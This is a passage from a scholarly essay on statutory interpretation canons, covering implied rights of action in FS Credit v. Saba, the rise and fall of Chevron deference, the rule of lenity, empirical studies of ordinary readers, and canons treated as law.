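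The next year Congress rewrote section 47(b) and removed "shall be void". Under the new version, a contract that violates the Act is unenforceable unless a court finds that enforcing it would be fairer and consistent with the Act's purposes. If the parties have carried it out, "a court may not deny rescission at the instance of any party" unless it makes a similar finding.

On June 11, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the new wording did not let Saba sue. Barrett wrote for the majority that a statute creates a private right only through "rights-creating language" about the people it protects. Section 47(b) instead governs what courts do when parties are already before them for another reason, such as a state-law claim for breach of contract. She treated rescission as a remedy, not a ground for suing. Courts had traditionally refused to undo an illegal contract once the parties had performed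 it, and on her reading the section only removes that obstacle. She noted that the Act expressly allows two other kinds of private suit, so Congress knew how to authorize one.

Barrett conceded that Saba "would have a point" if the year were 1979. But Congress had since deleted the words on which *Transamerica* relied, while keeping them in neighboring section 47(a) and in the Advisers Act, which it amended in the same law. She cited Scalia and Garner for the canon that a change in wording typically indicates a change in meaning.

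Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that Congress had replaced "void" with the word the Court had used in 1979 to explain what "void" entailed. The phrase "at the instance of any party" strengthened the point, since one dictionary definition of "at the instance of" is at the "suit" of someone. She also asked who would need rescission as a defense after both sides had performed the contract, when the person who wants to undo it is usually the one suing. She thought the express rights elsewhere in the Act mainly concerned damages, because Congress had learned from *Transamerica* that it needed to be explicit about damages but not about rescission.

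Jackson then turned to the committee reports on the 1980 amendments. Both committees thought the SEC had too few staff to pursue most violations. The House committee noted the Supreme Court's turn toward "strict construction", criticized the Court's refusal to allow damages in *Transamerica*, and said that it "expects the courts to imply private rights of action under this legislation". Jackson had seldom seen a clearer statement of what Congress wanted. Barrett answered that this passage concerned securities law in general, and that the pages on section 47(b) describe a remedy without mentioning a right to sue.

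Justice Elena Kagan joined the parts of Jackson's dissent on text, structure and the statute's earlier versions, but not her discussion of the reports. She would consult legislative history only when a text remains "stubbornly ambiguous" after careful review, and she did not find this text ambiguous. Three justices therefore thought the statute provided the right even without considering the reports.

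### What drafters could rely on in 1980

Jackson has the stronger argument that Congress relied on the rules of its day. A drafter who looked up the law in 1980 would have found a 1979 ruling, unanimous on this point, that inferred a right to rescission from the word "void". She could reasonably have thought that "rescission at the instance of any party" was at least as clear.

The deletion is weaker evidence than Barrett suggests, because Congress had another reason to drop "void". The word is absolute, and the new version lets judges uphold an illegal contract when that would be fairer. This explains the rewrite without assuming anyone wanted to stop investors from suing. Barrett faulted the dissent for not asking why Congress reworked the section, and a firm answer would have helped either side.

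Her best argument is that the House committee had noticed the Court's growing reluctance to infer private rights, yet did not write one into the bill. She suggested that the committee may have feared losing votes, and cited Gluck and Bressman's survey in support. Jackson cited the same survey as evidence that lawmakers pay more attention to committee reports than to statutory text.

A shortage of votes matters less than Barrett implied, because if *Transamerica* already gave investors the right to rescission, the opponents of that right needed the majority in 1980. Barrett could answer that only the text is law, whatever the committee hoped. But she had accepted that the law in 1979 included a right to sue that the text did not mention.

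In The Regulatory Review's *Legislative History and Implied Causes of Action in Retreat*, David Zaring called the case a close question and the majority's test nearly a clear statement rule. Saba may still have other ways to challenge the funds, such as state law.

The reliance argument is simpler for a statute that nobody has rewritten. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* (2025), the Court held that Medicaid patients could not sue to enforce their choice of health-care provider. Gluck explains in *When rules of statutory interpretation change midstream* that the Court found no unmistakably clear right in the statute, which dates from 1965. She argues that Congress could hardly have known then to supply one. She also traces the practice of reading statutes by their purpose through rulings from 1892, 1944 and 1979, although the Court described its earlier approach as a brief experiment.

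### Forty years of deference to agencies

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to treat a whole factory as a single "source" of pollution. A company could then replace one piece of equipment without a new permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court found the Clean Air Act unclear on the point and accepted the agency's reading. It told courts to ask first whether Congress had settled the question and, if not, to accept any reasonable answer from the agency that administers the statute, even if the judges would have chosen another.

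Drafters learned the *Chevron* rule, which Gluck and Bressman classed as a feedback canon. Scalia had predicted in 1989 that they would. He admitted that Congress's presumed wish to leave unclear points to agencies was fictional, but argued that *Chevron* was useful as a background rule against which Congress could legislate.

Congress could also opt out of *Chevron* with a single sentence. Kagan pointed out in 2024 that Congress had passed or renewed hundreds of statutes since the decision, and that she knew of only two provisions that changed the rule. Bills to abolish deference altogether had failed. *Chevron* met two of the conditions that make a canon work as a convention unusually well, because drafters knew it and could easily avoid it.

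The Court did less well on consistency. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), it limited deference mainly to agencies that had power to make rules with the force of law and had used it. By then, Congress had written many statutes under what looked like a general rule of deference, and some of them gave agencies no such power. Slocum thinks the Court should have applied the new limit only to later statutes.

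The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring fishermen had to pay for government observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that interpretive presumptions are acceptable "only to the extent that they approximate reality", and that *Chevron*'s presumption was a fiction. He also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires reviewing courts to decide all relevant questions of law. The Court left in place earlier decisions accepting an agency's reading under *Chevron*.

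Roberts dealt with reliance briefly, writing that the Court had tinkered with *Chevron* so often that nobody, "Congress included", could reasonably expect a court to apply it in any particular case. This is a fair description of the later years, but a poor answer to someone who drafted a statute in 1990, before most of the tinkering. This reasoning also lets the Court weaken a rule for two decades and then cite the weakness as proof that nobody was relying on it.

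### One fiction rejected and others kept

Gluck, in *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, argues that the Court discarded one of the few canons that drafters knew and used, because it failed a test that most other canons would also fail. For example, courts still presume that a term has the same meaning throughout the U.S. Code, though drafters rarely intend this. Gorsuch wrote separately that *Chevron* lacked the long history of other interpretive rules, but Gluck lists several that are newer than *Chevron*. In 2001, for instance, the Court adopted the presumption that Congress does not make large changes through minor provisions.

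She also asks why Congress's habits mattered at all. Barrett argued in a 2017 article that textualists use canons because the canons reflect how the public understands language, not how legislators do. Gorsuch takes a similar view. If they are right, *Chevron* could not be wrong merely because it misdescribed Congress's habits.

The best answer to Gluck is that *Chevron* was a different kind of rule. Most linguistic canons concern what words convey to a reader. In *FS Credit*, Barrett wrote that judges look for the intent a reasonable person would gather from the text, and that their task is "to read words, not minds". On that view, *expressio unius* can approximate reality if ordinary readers understand lists that way, even if drafters do not follow it. But no ordinary reader takes an unclear sentence to mean whatever an agency reasonably decides. The Court could also rely on a statute that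 requires judges to settle legal questions themselves, while no statute requires them to ignore the rule against superfluities.

This is a good reason to treat *Chevron* differently from linguistic canons. It does not support clear statement rules, which also make a judge reject the reading an ordinary person would choose. Barrett has suggested that such canons need a basis in the Constitution. Gluck replies that courts also favor arbitration and read tax exemptions narrowly, and it is hard to see what in the Constitution requires either. She adds that *Loper Bright* cites *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case on the judiciary's duty to say what the law is, in a way that implies Congress could not restore *Chevron*. If so, the Court did not need to discuss whether deference matched Congress's expectations.

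Calling *Chevron* a "fiction" also blurs the difference between prediction and convention. *Chevron* was doubtful as a prediction that drafters leave points unclear so that agencies will decide them. Drafters leave some points unclear by accident or because members cannot agree, and they can know that an agency will fill a gap without having created it for that purpose. Scalia's defense required only that drafters know who would decide unclear points, and the survey supports him on that. Roberts tested the rule as a prediction and discussed its value as a convention only in the short passage on reliance.

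### Which rules to apply to old statutes

One remedy is to read each statute by the rules that courts used when Congress passed it. Scalia once seemed to favor this. In a 1987 case on state immunity, he wrote that if Congress had based statutes on an assumption reasonably drawn from the Court's decisions, judges could not read those statutes "as though the assumption never existed", even if it proved wrong. This position is hard to reconcile with his opinion in *Sandoval*.

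In practice, judges would struggle to find out what the old rules were because, as Gluck points out, American courts have never applied a fixed set of canons consistently. Many statutes also contain provisions from different periods. In the Investment Company Act, section 47(a) still has the "shall be void" wording, section 47(b) dates from 1980, and Congress added one of the express rights to sue in 1970. A judge might have to read neighboring paragraphs by different rules. Drafters told Shobe that they usually reuse wording from earlier bills, so the same phrase could have one effect in an old statute and another in the statute that copied it.

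Shobe's own proposal, which he calls intertemporal interpretation, would match a judge's method to how Congress drafted in each period, not to the canons that courts then used. Judges would read the exact wording of recent statutes more closely and look beyond the text more often in older ones. This would probably have helped Saba a little, but only because Congress had fewer professional drafters in 1980. It would not protect Congress's reliance on *Transamerica* as such. Shobe also concedes that judges often cannot tell who worked on a provision, so they would have to go by general trends.

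Slocum would let courts change canons, but changes to the most powerful ones would apply only to future statutes. These are the canons that allow or require a judge to adopt a reading other than the one the text best supports, such as clear statement rules and *Chevron*. Changes to linguistic canons and tiebreakers would apply immediately to all statutes. He draws the line there partly because he admits that much of Congress's supposed reliance on canons is fictional. Drafters are most likely to have noticed the rules that can override their plain words.

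He allows two main exceptions. A court should apply a new rule to old statutes if the Constitution requires it, or if the old rule was too unclear for anyone to rely on. He uses the second exception to defend *Chevron*, which the Court announced in 1984 and applied to a statute that Congress had last amended in 1977. Before *Chevron*, courts sometimes deferred to agencies and sometimes ignored them, so drafters lost little when the Court adopted a clearer rule.

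Under Slocum's approach, the Court in *FS Credit* would have asked whether its demand for rights-creating language was newer than the 1980 amendment. If so, it would have judged the amendment by the standard of *Transamerica*, and Saba would have had a strong case. A court could easily avoid the same result, as *Loper Bright* shows. Roberts called *Chevron* unworkable and hinted that it was unconstitutional, which would satisfy both exceptions, though Slocum had found no evidence in 2008 that *Chevron* was unworkable. Gluck blames the confusion on the Court, which told judges to try the "traditional tools" of interpretation before deferring but never ranked them.

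Judges would also have to admit when they were changing a rule, which they seldom do. In *Chevron*, for example, the Court claimed to be restating "well-settled principles". Another objection is that a litigant has less reason to argue for a better rule if it will not apply to her own case. Slocum answers that the parties would still argue about whether a rule was new and whether it should reach older statutes. He thinks this would force judges to be more candid.

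The remaining choice is to apply today's rules to every statute, which is roughly what courts do. Lawyers then have one set of rules to learn, and a person can read two statutes side by side without researching when Congress passed each. But this changes what old statutes do without a vote. Congress could in theory search the whole U.S. Code and add the words that courts now require, though Gluck considers the task impossibly large. Changing the rules can also unsettle decided cases. Gluck cites a count from Michigan, where a textualist majority on the state supreme court overruled thirty-four precedents between 1999 and 2008, compared with eight in the previous decade.

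Slocum's proposal seems the best of these for a small number of strong defaults, provided the Court announces a clear date for each change. Judges already ask whether events happened before or after a statute took effect, and they often choose dictionaries from the time of enactment. Keeping separate rules for hundreds of linguistic canons would be much harder, and it would protect drafters who mostly did not rely on those canons.

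The proposal faces a different problem with each default. *Chevron* deference has a clear beginning and end, and drafters knew about the doctrine. But if the 1946 Act always required judges to decide legal questions for themselves, preserving deference for older statutes would mean continuing to disobey the Act. No similar statute prevents courts from preserving implied rights of action. The difficulty there is choosing a cutoff date, because the Court tightened its approach in stages between 1975 and 2001, and the amendment in *FS Credit* was enacted partway through that period.

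Present practice protects some reliance, but unevenly. The Court is reluctant to overturn its earlier reading of a statute, even when it has since changed the general rule. An investment adviser's client can therefore still sue under section 215 to undo an illegal contract, because the Court decided *Transamerica* in 1979 and Congress left the wording alone. Saba cannot sue under section 47(b), which had identical wording until Congress revised it. A drafter who compared the two sections might well conclude that leaving old wording alone is safer.

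## The rule of lenity: fair notice to the people a statute binds

Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal statute in favor of the accused. The arguments from coordination and reliance assume that drafters know what courts do, but lenity has a defense that does not depend on drafters. English judges developed the rule in the seventeenth century, when more and more felonies carried the death penalty. American courts now usually give three reasons for it: people should have fair notice of what the state will punish, only legislatures should create crimes, and doubts should be resolved in favor of liberty.

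### A stolen airplane

The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle transported an airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A federal court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a crime to move a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. The act defined the term to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

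An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so on a literal reading McBoyle was guilty. The government could also have used *expressio unius* to argue that because the definition made an exception only for trains, it did not exclude aircraft.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, reversed the conviction. He accepted that "vehicle" can mean something that travels by air, but thought that in everyday speech the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land". The vehicles the act listed by name all move on land. Airplanes were well known in 1919, but nobody mentioned them in the committee reports or debates.

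Holmes then gave a reason that does not depend on what Congress meant. He conceded that a criminal is unlikely to study the law before he steals, but thought the law should still give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". He refused to extend the act on the speculation that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of airplanes. A judge trying to predict Congress's wishes might well have accepted that speculation, since it is hard to see why Congress would care about stolen trucks but not stolen airplanes. Congress added aircraft to the act in 1945.

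Holmes did not mention lenity by name, and his reading of the list might have decided the case without the argument from fair warning. That argument matters more when a statute's words are less clear.

### Whether drafters know the rule

Scalia and Garner give another defense of lenity in *Reading Law*. They argue that drafters and readers must know rules "so deeply ingrained", and that courts can therefore treat these rules as inseparable from the meaning of the text. This is the familiar claim that Congress writes against a background of settled canons. Lenity ought to be one of the best examples, because few canons are older.

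Gluck and Bressman found little support for this claim. Of the 65 respondents in their survey who had helped draft criminal legislation, only 23 (35%) knew the rule of lenity by name. Fifteen of the 23 worked for the House or Senate Judiciary Committees, which handle most criminal law. The survey asked only about the name, so the share who understood the idea may be well above 35%.

Gluck and Bressman would not have been surprised if drafters had known the rule of lenity and disagreed with it, because elected officials like to look tough on crime and many state legislatures have tried to abolish the rule. They suspect that judges insist that drafters know the rule because judges are uncomfortable admitting that it brings in a value from outside the statute.

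### Why nobody has to know the rule

The fair-notice argument starts from the principle that a government may punish people only for breaking rules it has already announced. It announces a criminal law by publishing the text. If a sensible reader could conclude that the text does not cover what she plans to do, the government has not clearly warned her that she will be punished for it. A court that convicts her anyway is applying a rule that became definite only when the court decided her case. The court should therefore choose the reading under which she is innocent.

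None of these steps refers to the people who wrote the statute. Suppose the drafters of the 1919 act had never heard of lenity and intended to cover airplanes. Their ignorance would be a serious problem for the coordination argument, because they would not have known that they had to be explicit. Under the fair-notice argument, their ignorance explains why the text was unclear but does not make the warning any clearer.

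The accused does not have to know the rule of lenity either. It limits what a court may punish, so it protects even people who have never read a statute. Similarly, a driver who never looks at road signs is still better off if the police can fine people only for exceeding a posted limit.

Under the rule of lenity, some people whom Congress wanted to punish will go free until it amends the law. The fair-notice argument rests on the assumption that this is a less serious mistake than imprisoning someone without fair warning. In the calculation about drafters and the presumption against extraterritoriality, every misreading counted as equally bad, but someone who accepts the fair-notice argument would give wrongful convictions more weight.

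McBoyle has a fairly weak claim to this protection. He knew that the airplane was stolen and can hardly have thought that handling stolen property was lawful, so he could complain only that he had no clear warning of this particular federal penalty. A woman who keeps a pet pig in her kitchen has a stronger complaint if a court decides that the pig is one of the "other animals" for which she needed a permit, because keeping a pig would give her no reason to suspect that she was committing an offense.

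### How much doubt is enough

Two U.S. Supreme Court justices debated the purpose and strength of lenity in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Wooden had broken into ten units of a storage facility in one night. Years later he was caught with a gun, which his criminal record barred him from having. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for this offense if the person has three earlier convictions for certain serious crimes committed on different "occasions". The justices agreed that the ten burglaries took place on one occasion, so the minimum did not apply.

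Justice Kagan's majority opinion told courts to weigh several factors when they count occasions. Justice Gorsuch thought this would give too little guidance in hard cases and that lenity should decide them. *Rule of Lenity* (2022), a post on a Florida legal blog, quotes his answer to the objection that hardly anyone reads statutes. He conceded that most people do not spend their leisure time reading them, but replied that fair notice "isn't about indulging a fantasy". He said that it protects the promise that people "can suffer penalties only for violating standing rules announced in advance".

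This answer to the objection seems right, because a promise not to punish people under unannounced rules has value even for those who never check the rules. But the answer also changes the meaning of "notice" from what people know or would probably guess to what they could find out from the text if they tried.

The justices also disagreed about when a statute is unclear enough for lenity to apply. Courts have often required a "grievous ambiguity" that remains after they have used every other interpretive tool. *On Lenity* explains that Gorsuch would apply the rule whenever there is reasonable doubt about a statute's meaning, before consulting legislative history or the statute's purpose. Justice Kavanaugh defended the stricter test, under which lenity will rarely if ever decide a case, because judges can nearly always settle on a best reading by other means.

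According to the Federalist Society, Kavanaugh thought another presumption dealt with Gorsuch's concern about notice. Courts presume that a crime requires *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, and he suggested that they could sometimes require proof that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. This would protect someone who breaks an obscure regulation by accident. It would not have helped McBoyle, who knew the airplane was stolen, or Wooden, whose sentence depended on how courts count old burglaries rather than on his state of mind.

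If the purpose of lenity is fair notice, Gorsuch's version suits it better. If a judge needs a committee report to find out what a criminal statute means, that is good evidence that its text did not warn the public. The stricter test also makes lenity a last resort for judges, when it is supposed to protect readers. But Kavanaugh can fairly object that "reasonable doubt" about a statute is hard to measure. Lawyers on both sides of an appeal usually have reasonable arguments, and if that were enough, lenity would decide a great many cases.

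The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. SCOTUSblog reports that every federal court of appeals has applied both tests, and that the full Fifth Circuit recently observed that the Supreme Court does not seem to have chosen between them. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule that treats some kits for building guns at home as firearms. Popkin (2025), in a supplement to a law casebook, quotes the majority's conclusion that lenity has no role where "text, context, and structure" decide the case. Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have applied lenity. Justice Gorsuch, who favors a strong version of lenity, wrote the majority opinion, which shows that even a strong version does little for the accused once a judge is confident about the text.

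### Courts as agents of the public

Lenity applies only to laws that punish people. In *Congressional Insiders and Outsiders* (2017), Barrett, then a law professor, proposed a more general reason to read statutes as the public would. She contrasted a hypothetical insider, who knows how Congress works, with an ordinary reader who does not. In *Progressive Textualism*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) quote her view that textualists are "agents of the people" who read as "an ordinary English speaker" would.

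If she is right, a survey of drafters cannot discredit a linguistic canon that matches how the public reads.

Tsoi, a lawyer and philosopher, replied in the *University of Richmond Law Review* in 2025 that this argument uses the appeal of fair notice in criminal law to justify textualism in general. He finds two gaps in it. The first is the assumption that serving the public always means reading a statute as an outsider would. People may reasonably expect an agency to obey an instruction from Congress even if an outsider could not find that instruction in the text.

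Tsoi's point also applies to the hospital that lost its grant because a drafter added the words "and hospitals" elsewhere in the statute. The hospital needed the money, which Congress had probably meant it to have, and because it faced no punishment, it did not need protection from surprise. A judge who cared about the public could reasonably consult the drafting history to find out what Congress meant.

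The second gap concerns cases where the outsider's view clearly matters, such as criminal trials. Tsoi argues that even there, a textualist's conclusions may not be what we can fairly expect an outsider to understand. A judge may compare distant sections, consult several dictionaries and apply a canon with a Latin name. Researchers can test whether ordinary people would reach the same reading.

### Asking ordinary readers

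Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) ran the first experiment on whether ordinary people follow legal canons, reported in *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*. They recruited 4,500 people online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, and kept the 4,430 who passed basic checks. Each person read short rules and chose between possible meanings, without hearing about any canon. One group read laws, another read a company's rules for its employees, and a third read rules containing invented words such as "mokah".

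The researchers wanted to know whether a certain pattern of words leads readers to apply a canon on their own. They did not ask people to decide real cases like *McBoyle*, because the answers would have depended on the details of each dispute. The table shows how often readers applied three canons about lists.

| Wording | Reading that follows the canon | Readers of laws | Readers of company rules |
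|---|---|---|---|
| "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" | Only alcoholic drinks (*ejusdem generis*) | 70% | 62% |
| "records, documents, or tangible objects" | Only objects similar to records or documents (*noscitur a sociis*) | 62% | 63% |
| The same words, in a rule about erasing writing | Only objects similar to records or documents (*noscitur a sociis*) | 78% | 83% |
| "a bank; a financial institution; or a savings and loan association" | A bank that handles money, not a riverbank (*noscitur a sociis*) | 88% | 77% |
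| "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats" | A pet rabbit is allowed (*expressio unius*) | 52% | 36% |

The percentages are less precise than the size of the study suggests. To stop one question from influencing another, the main analysis used only each person's first answer, which left about 67 people per question among those who read laws. If 67 people chose between two answers by tossing coins, the share choosing one answer would usually fall between 38% and 62%. So the 62% who took "tangible objects" narrowly are only weak evidence for the canon, while the 88% who understood "bank" are strong evidence.

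That second row comes from *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which a fisherman got rid of undersized fish to hide them from inspectors. The government charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court held that a fish was not a tangible object under this law, which covered only things people use to record or preserve information. Roughly three in five readers of the test law also thought the words were limited in a similar way, and the rest would have included a fish.

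Most readers did not follow the rule of the last antecedent. When a law allowed people to park "cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends", they thought that all three were limited to weekends, as the series-qualifier canon predicts. A comma before "on weekends" made no significant difference.

The test law for "include" provided that "motor vehicle" shall include cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, which is the definition from *McBoyle* without its general phrase at the end. People who read this law tended to treat the list as complete. Lawyers presume that such a list is open, and drafters told Gluck and Bressman that they use "including" to keep lists open. A drafter who follows the standard advice could therefore write a criminal statute that courts read more broadly than the public does.

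Tobia and colleagues then gave the legal questions to 122 students at two American law schools who were about to take, or had just begun, a course on legislation. The students' answers were mostly similar to those of the earlier participants, but they paid more attention to commas and were divided over "include". They were more willing to follow *expressio unius*, though Tobia and colleagues describe them as accepting it in one place and class their answers as unclear in the summary table.

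In two later experiments, Chen (2025) tested whether four canons influenced how more than 1,500 English speakers read ambiguous text. *Expressio unius* did, but *noscitur a sociis* and the rule of the last antecedent did not seem to. These results agree with the earlier study by Tobia and colleagues on the last antecedent but differ on the other two canons. That study used only one example of *expressio unius* and three of *noscitur*, so it would be unwise to treat either canon as a settled fact about English.

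Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, studied 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by preferring one canon to another. He asked 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers how they read the wording. Typically, about three-quarters of participants agreed on a reading, and the court had chosen the same reading in about four out of five cases. This is good evidence against the view that judges use canons only to disguise their preferences.

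Frequent agreement between courts and most readers is less reassuring for someone who needs a warning. Suppose three-quarters of readers favor one meaning in every dispute and courts adopt that meaning 80% of the time. On average, 65% of readers would then agree with the court (0.8 × 75% plus 0.2 × 25%), and about one in three would be surprised by the result. Many of the disputes were not criminal, and real majorities vary in size, but lenity would still often be needed even if judges always followed the majority of readers.

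### Values that readers already assume

Some substantive canons may also describe how people read. Tobia and Slocum (2022), in *The Interpretation of Law*, tested this with 1,520 people and found that the presumption against applying laws retroactively matches how ordinary readers generally understand rules. Courts usually defend that presumption by arguing that it is unfair to change the consequences of past actions.

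In a later article, *The Linguistic and Substantive Canons*, Slocum and Tobia (2023) explain the result with a school rule: "Children may have one scoop of ice cream with lunch." They suspect few readers would think a child had broken the rule by eating two scoops before the school announced it, or at home on a Saturday. Neither limit is in the rule's text, but people assume both. A canon can therefore both protect a value and describe what a text communicates.

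Slocum and Tobia tested legal, business, religious and sports rules, some offering rewards and others imposing punishments. Many people assumed that a rule applied only to future conduct, especially if it punished someone. Slocum and Tobia also argue that ordinary understanding may support the presumption against extraterritoriality and the presumption against implied repeal, under which a new statute does not repeal an old one without saying so. In the earlier experiment on linguistic canons, most people who read a law about "any law enforcement officer" limited it to officers in the country that passed it, which is consistent with the argument about extraterritoriality.

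These canons are not a representative sample, because Slocum and Tobia picked ones that they expected readers to follow. They did not test lenity. A finding that ordinary people read unclear criminal laws narrowly would help a textualist argue that lenity is part of the text's meaning. The fair-notice argument does not depend on such a finding, because it is about what a court should do when readers reasonably disagree.

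### Notice to lawyers and notice to everyone else

Fair notice most clearly supports lenity and the presumption against retroactive punishment. It also supports *ejusdem generis* and *noscitur a sociis* when they narrow a penalty, because many readers would have narrowed it too. It usually counts against a linguistic canon that would widen a penalty, because even if most readers would follow the canon, the others have had no clear warning.

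Fair notice offers little support for the rule against superfluities. Tobia and colleagues did not test the rule, and it can easily widen a prohibition, as it did when the Supreme Court read "harm" in the Endangered Species Act to cover the destruction of habitat. A landowner who wonders whether she may cut down some trees is unlikely to ask whether one verb in a definition would otherwise duplicate another. Fair notice better supports the presumption of consistent usage, at least when the reader can find the other uses of a term nearby, since few people could compare terms across the whole U.S. Code.

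Fair notice and lenity can lead to different results when a court applies *expressio unius*. Most people thought that the company's ban on dogs and cats also covered a rabbit, presumably because they guessed the ban's purpose and applied it to another pet. If such a rule carried a criminal penalty, a man who brought a rabbit could hardly claim that everyone would have thought it was allowed. A court that took lenity seriously would still acquit him, because the rule does not mention rabbits. A defense of that result has to rely on Gorsuch's idea of announced rules, or on the principle that only legislatures create crimes, rather than on what most people expect.

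Lawyers and laypeople can also need different things from the same canon. Manning argues that textualists should follow the conventions of lawyers, while Barrett's ordinary English speaker would not know many of those conventions. Notice to lawyers may be enough for an investment fund, which can consult them before it acts. A technical rule might serve the fund better than ordinary usage if courts apply the rule predictably, because the fund's lawyers could then give a firm answer. Lawyers are also fairly good at judging ordinary usage. When Martínez paid them for accuracy, they predicted the majority reading about as often as courts had chosen it.

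Someone who cannot afford advice, or has no reason to think he needs it, is in a different position. Avondale Lockhart was the defendant in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the case about a list of sexual offenses that ended with the words "involving a minor". His earlier offense was against an adult, but it still triggered a ten-year minimum sentence because the majority applied the rule of the last antecedent. The majority refused to apply lenity because it thought the ordinary canons had settled the meaning.

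Kagan objected in dissent that people do not talk this way. If a friend wants to meet an actor, director or producer involved with a new film, she means an actor from that film. The experiments on parking rules, published six years later, support Kagan. By applying a canon that most readers do not follow, the Court left Lockhart with a longer sentence and denied him the benefit of the doubt. Lawyers could not have warned him with confidence either, because they would have had to predict which of two opposing canons the Court would choose.

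## Interpretation acts and drafting manuals: are canons law whatever drafters know?

A canon that neither drafters nor ordinary readers follow can still bind a court if it is a rule of law, just as people must obey many laws they have never heard of. Legislatures have enacted some rules of interpretation, and the survey of drafters is largely irrelevant to those rules. It is harder to decide whether the same is true of canons that only judges have stated.

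### Rules that legislatures enacted

Suppose a statute requires a permit to keep "hens" in a residential district, and a man with one hen argues that one hen is not "hens". In most American states this argument fails, because the legislature has enacted a general rule that the plural includes the singular. The rule applies even if the statute's drafter did not know about it. Baude and Sachs (2017), in *The Law of Interpretation*, mention that the English Parliament once had to revise a statute on the theft of "horses" to cover the theft of one horse.

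The federal version is in the Dictionary Act, a short list of definitions that apply to every federal statute "unless the context indicates otherwise". It defines "person" to include corporations. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court relied on this definition when it held that a family-owned chain of craft shops could use a 1993 law protecting a person's exercise of religion. The dissenters replied that the context did indicate otherwise. Neither side thought the answer depended on whether the drafters in 1993 had remembered the definition.

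Another federal rule covers the repeal of a repeal. Suppose Congress bans a pesticide, later repeals the ban, and later still repeals the repeal. At common law the ban came back into force, because nothing was suspending it any longer. Congress reversed this rule in 1871, and a repealed statute now stays repealed unless the new law expressly revives it. The 1871 statute applies even when people get the rule wrong. For example, *Interpreting by the Book* (Ard 2010), a study of congressional drafting manuals, states the rule backwards in a table of canons.

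Even enacted rules are only defaults, because one Congress cannot bind the next. If the second pesticide law did nothing but lift the ban, the only reason to repeal it would be to restore the ban. Baude and Sachs think a court should then treat the ban as restored, even if the repeal doesn't expressly say so.

State legislatures have gone further. Scott surveyed their codes in *Codified Canons and the Common Law of Interpretation* (2010) and found many rules that courts elsewhere treat as canons. Minnesota's code, for example, includes *ejusdem generis*, the rule that particular words restrict the general words that follow them. It also requires courts to give effect to all of a law's provisions if possible, which is close to the rule against superfluities. In Minnesota, the greyhound's owner could cite a statute. Evidence that Minnesota's drafters write redundant laws would be a good reason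 for the legislature to amend the code, but a poor reason for a judge to ignore it.

Judges sometimes ignore such codes. Ard cites Gluck's research on power struggles in Connecticut, Michigan and Texas, where courts refused to follow interpretive rules that the legislature had enacted. The Texas legislature, for instance, authorized judges to consult legislative history even when a statute is clear, but in 1991 the state's highest criminal court declined to do so.

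### Why an unwritten canon might be law

Most canons that federal courts use do not appear in any statute. Baude and Sachs argue that some of them are law anyway, as part of the common law.

They begin by questioning the common assumption that a statute's legal effect is simply what its words mean. A text can have more than one meaning, and the study of language does not determine which one should count. They borrow an example from the law professor Larry Alexander. If a man writes "cherries" on a shopping list and his wife knows he means cherry tomatoes, she should buy cherry tomatoes. But an official checking the word "cherries" on a food label should ask what shoppers will understand, whatever the manufacturer had in mind.

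Sometimes there is no shared meaning to find. In an English case of 1864, a buyer and a seller agreed on a cargo of cotton from the ship *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing months apart, and each party was thinking of a different one. Under modern American contract law, if only one party had reason to know what the other meant, courts hold that party to the other's meaning. Other contract rules do not try to match anyone's wishes. If a contract of sale leaves out the quantity, a court may treat it as zero, the only amount the parties certainly did not want.

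Baude and Sachs then apply the same reasoning to statutes. They imagine a new federal law that punishes "any person who sends live geese through the mails". Two people who plan such a mailing can be guilty of conspiracy, and a sender who was legally insane has a defense, though the new law mentions neither. Both rules come from older statutes and apply whether or not anyone in Congress thought about them.

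Unwritten rules can limit a new statute too. Federal courts apply the defense of duress, which can excuse a person who commits a crime under threat, to offenses that Congress creates, even though no federal statute sets out the defense. Baude and Sachs argue that an unwritten rule of interpretation can limit a statute in the same way. The rule does not need to outrank the statute, because Congress remains free to displace it.

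The history of the repeal rule is some of the best evidence for the view that canons are law. Until 1871, the rule that a repealed law could revive was unwritten. Congress changed it by statute, though it could have told its drafters to adopt a different convention. A statute would be a strange way to correct a habit of speech, so this choice suggests that Congress regarded the old rule as law. In *Is 'the language of the law' a language?* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Baude answers the objection that a legal rule needs an official who announced it by describing many interpretive rules as authoritative customs that no particular lawmaker issued.

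### How to tell whether a canon is law

This theory would justify too much if it turned every habit of judges into law, so Baude and Sachs distinguish canons of language from canons of law. A canon of language fails if people do not write or speak the way it describes. A canon of law is valid if it follows from the practices that judges, officials and lawyers accept as sources of law, and it remains so until a statute displaces it or the common law changes. Drafters' ignorance may strengthen a canon of law, because Congress is unlikely to have displaced a rule it did not know about.

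Baude and Sachs treat lenity and the presumptions against retroactivity and extraterritoriality as canons of law, but *expressio unius*, *noscitur a sociis* and the rule of the last antecedent as canons of language. Their theory therefore does not help justify the decision against Avondale Lockhart, which still needs evidence that people write in line with the rule of the last antecedent.

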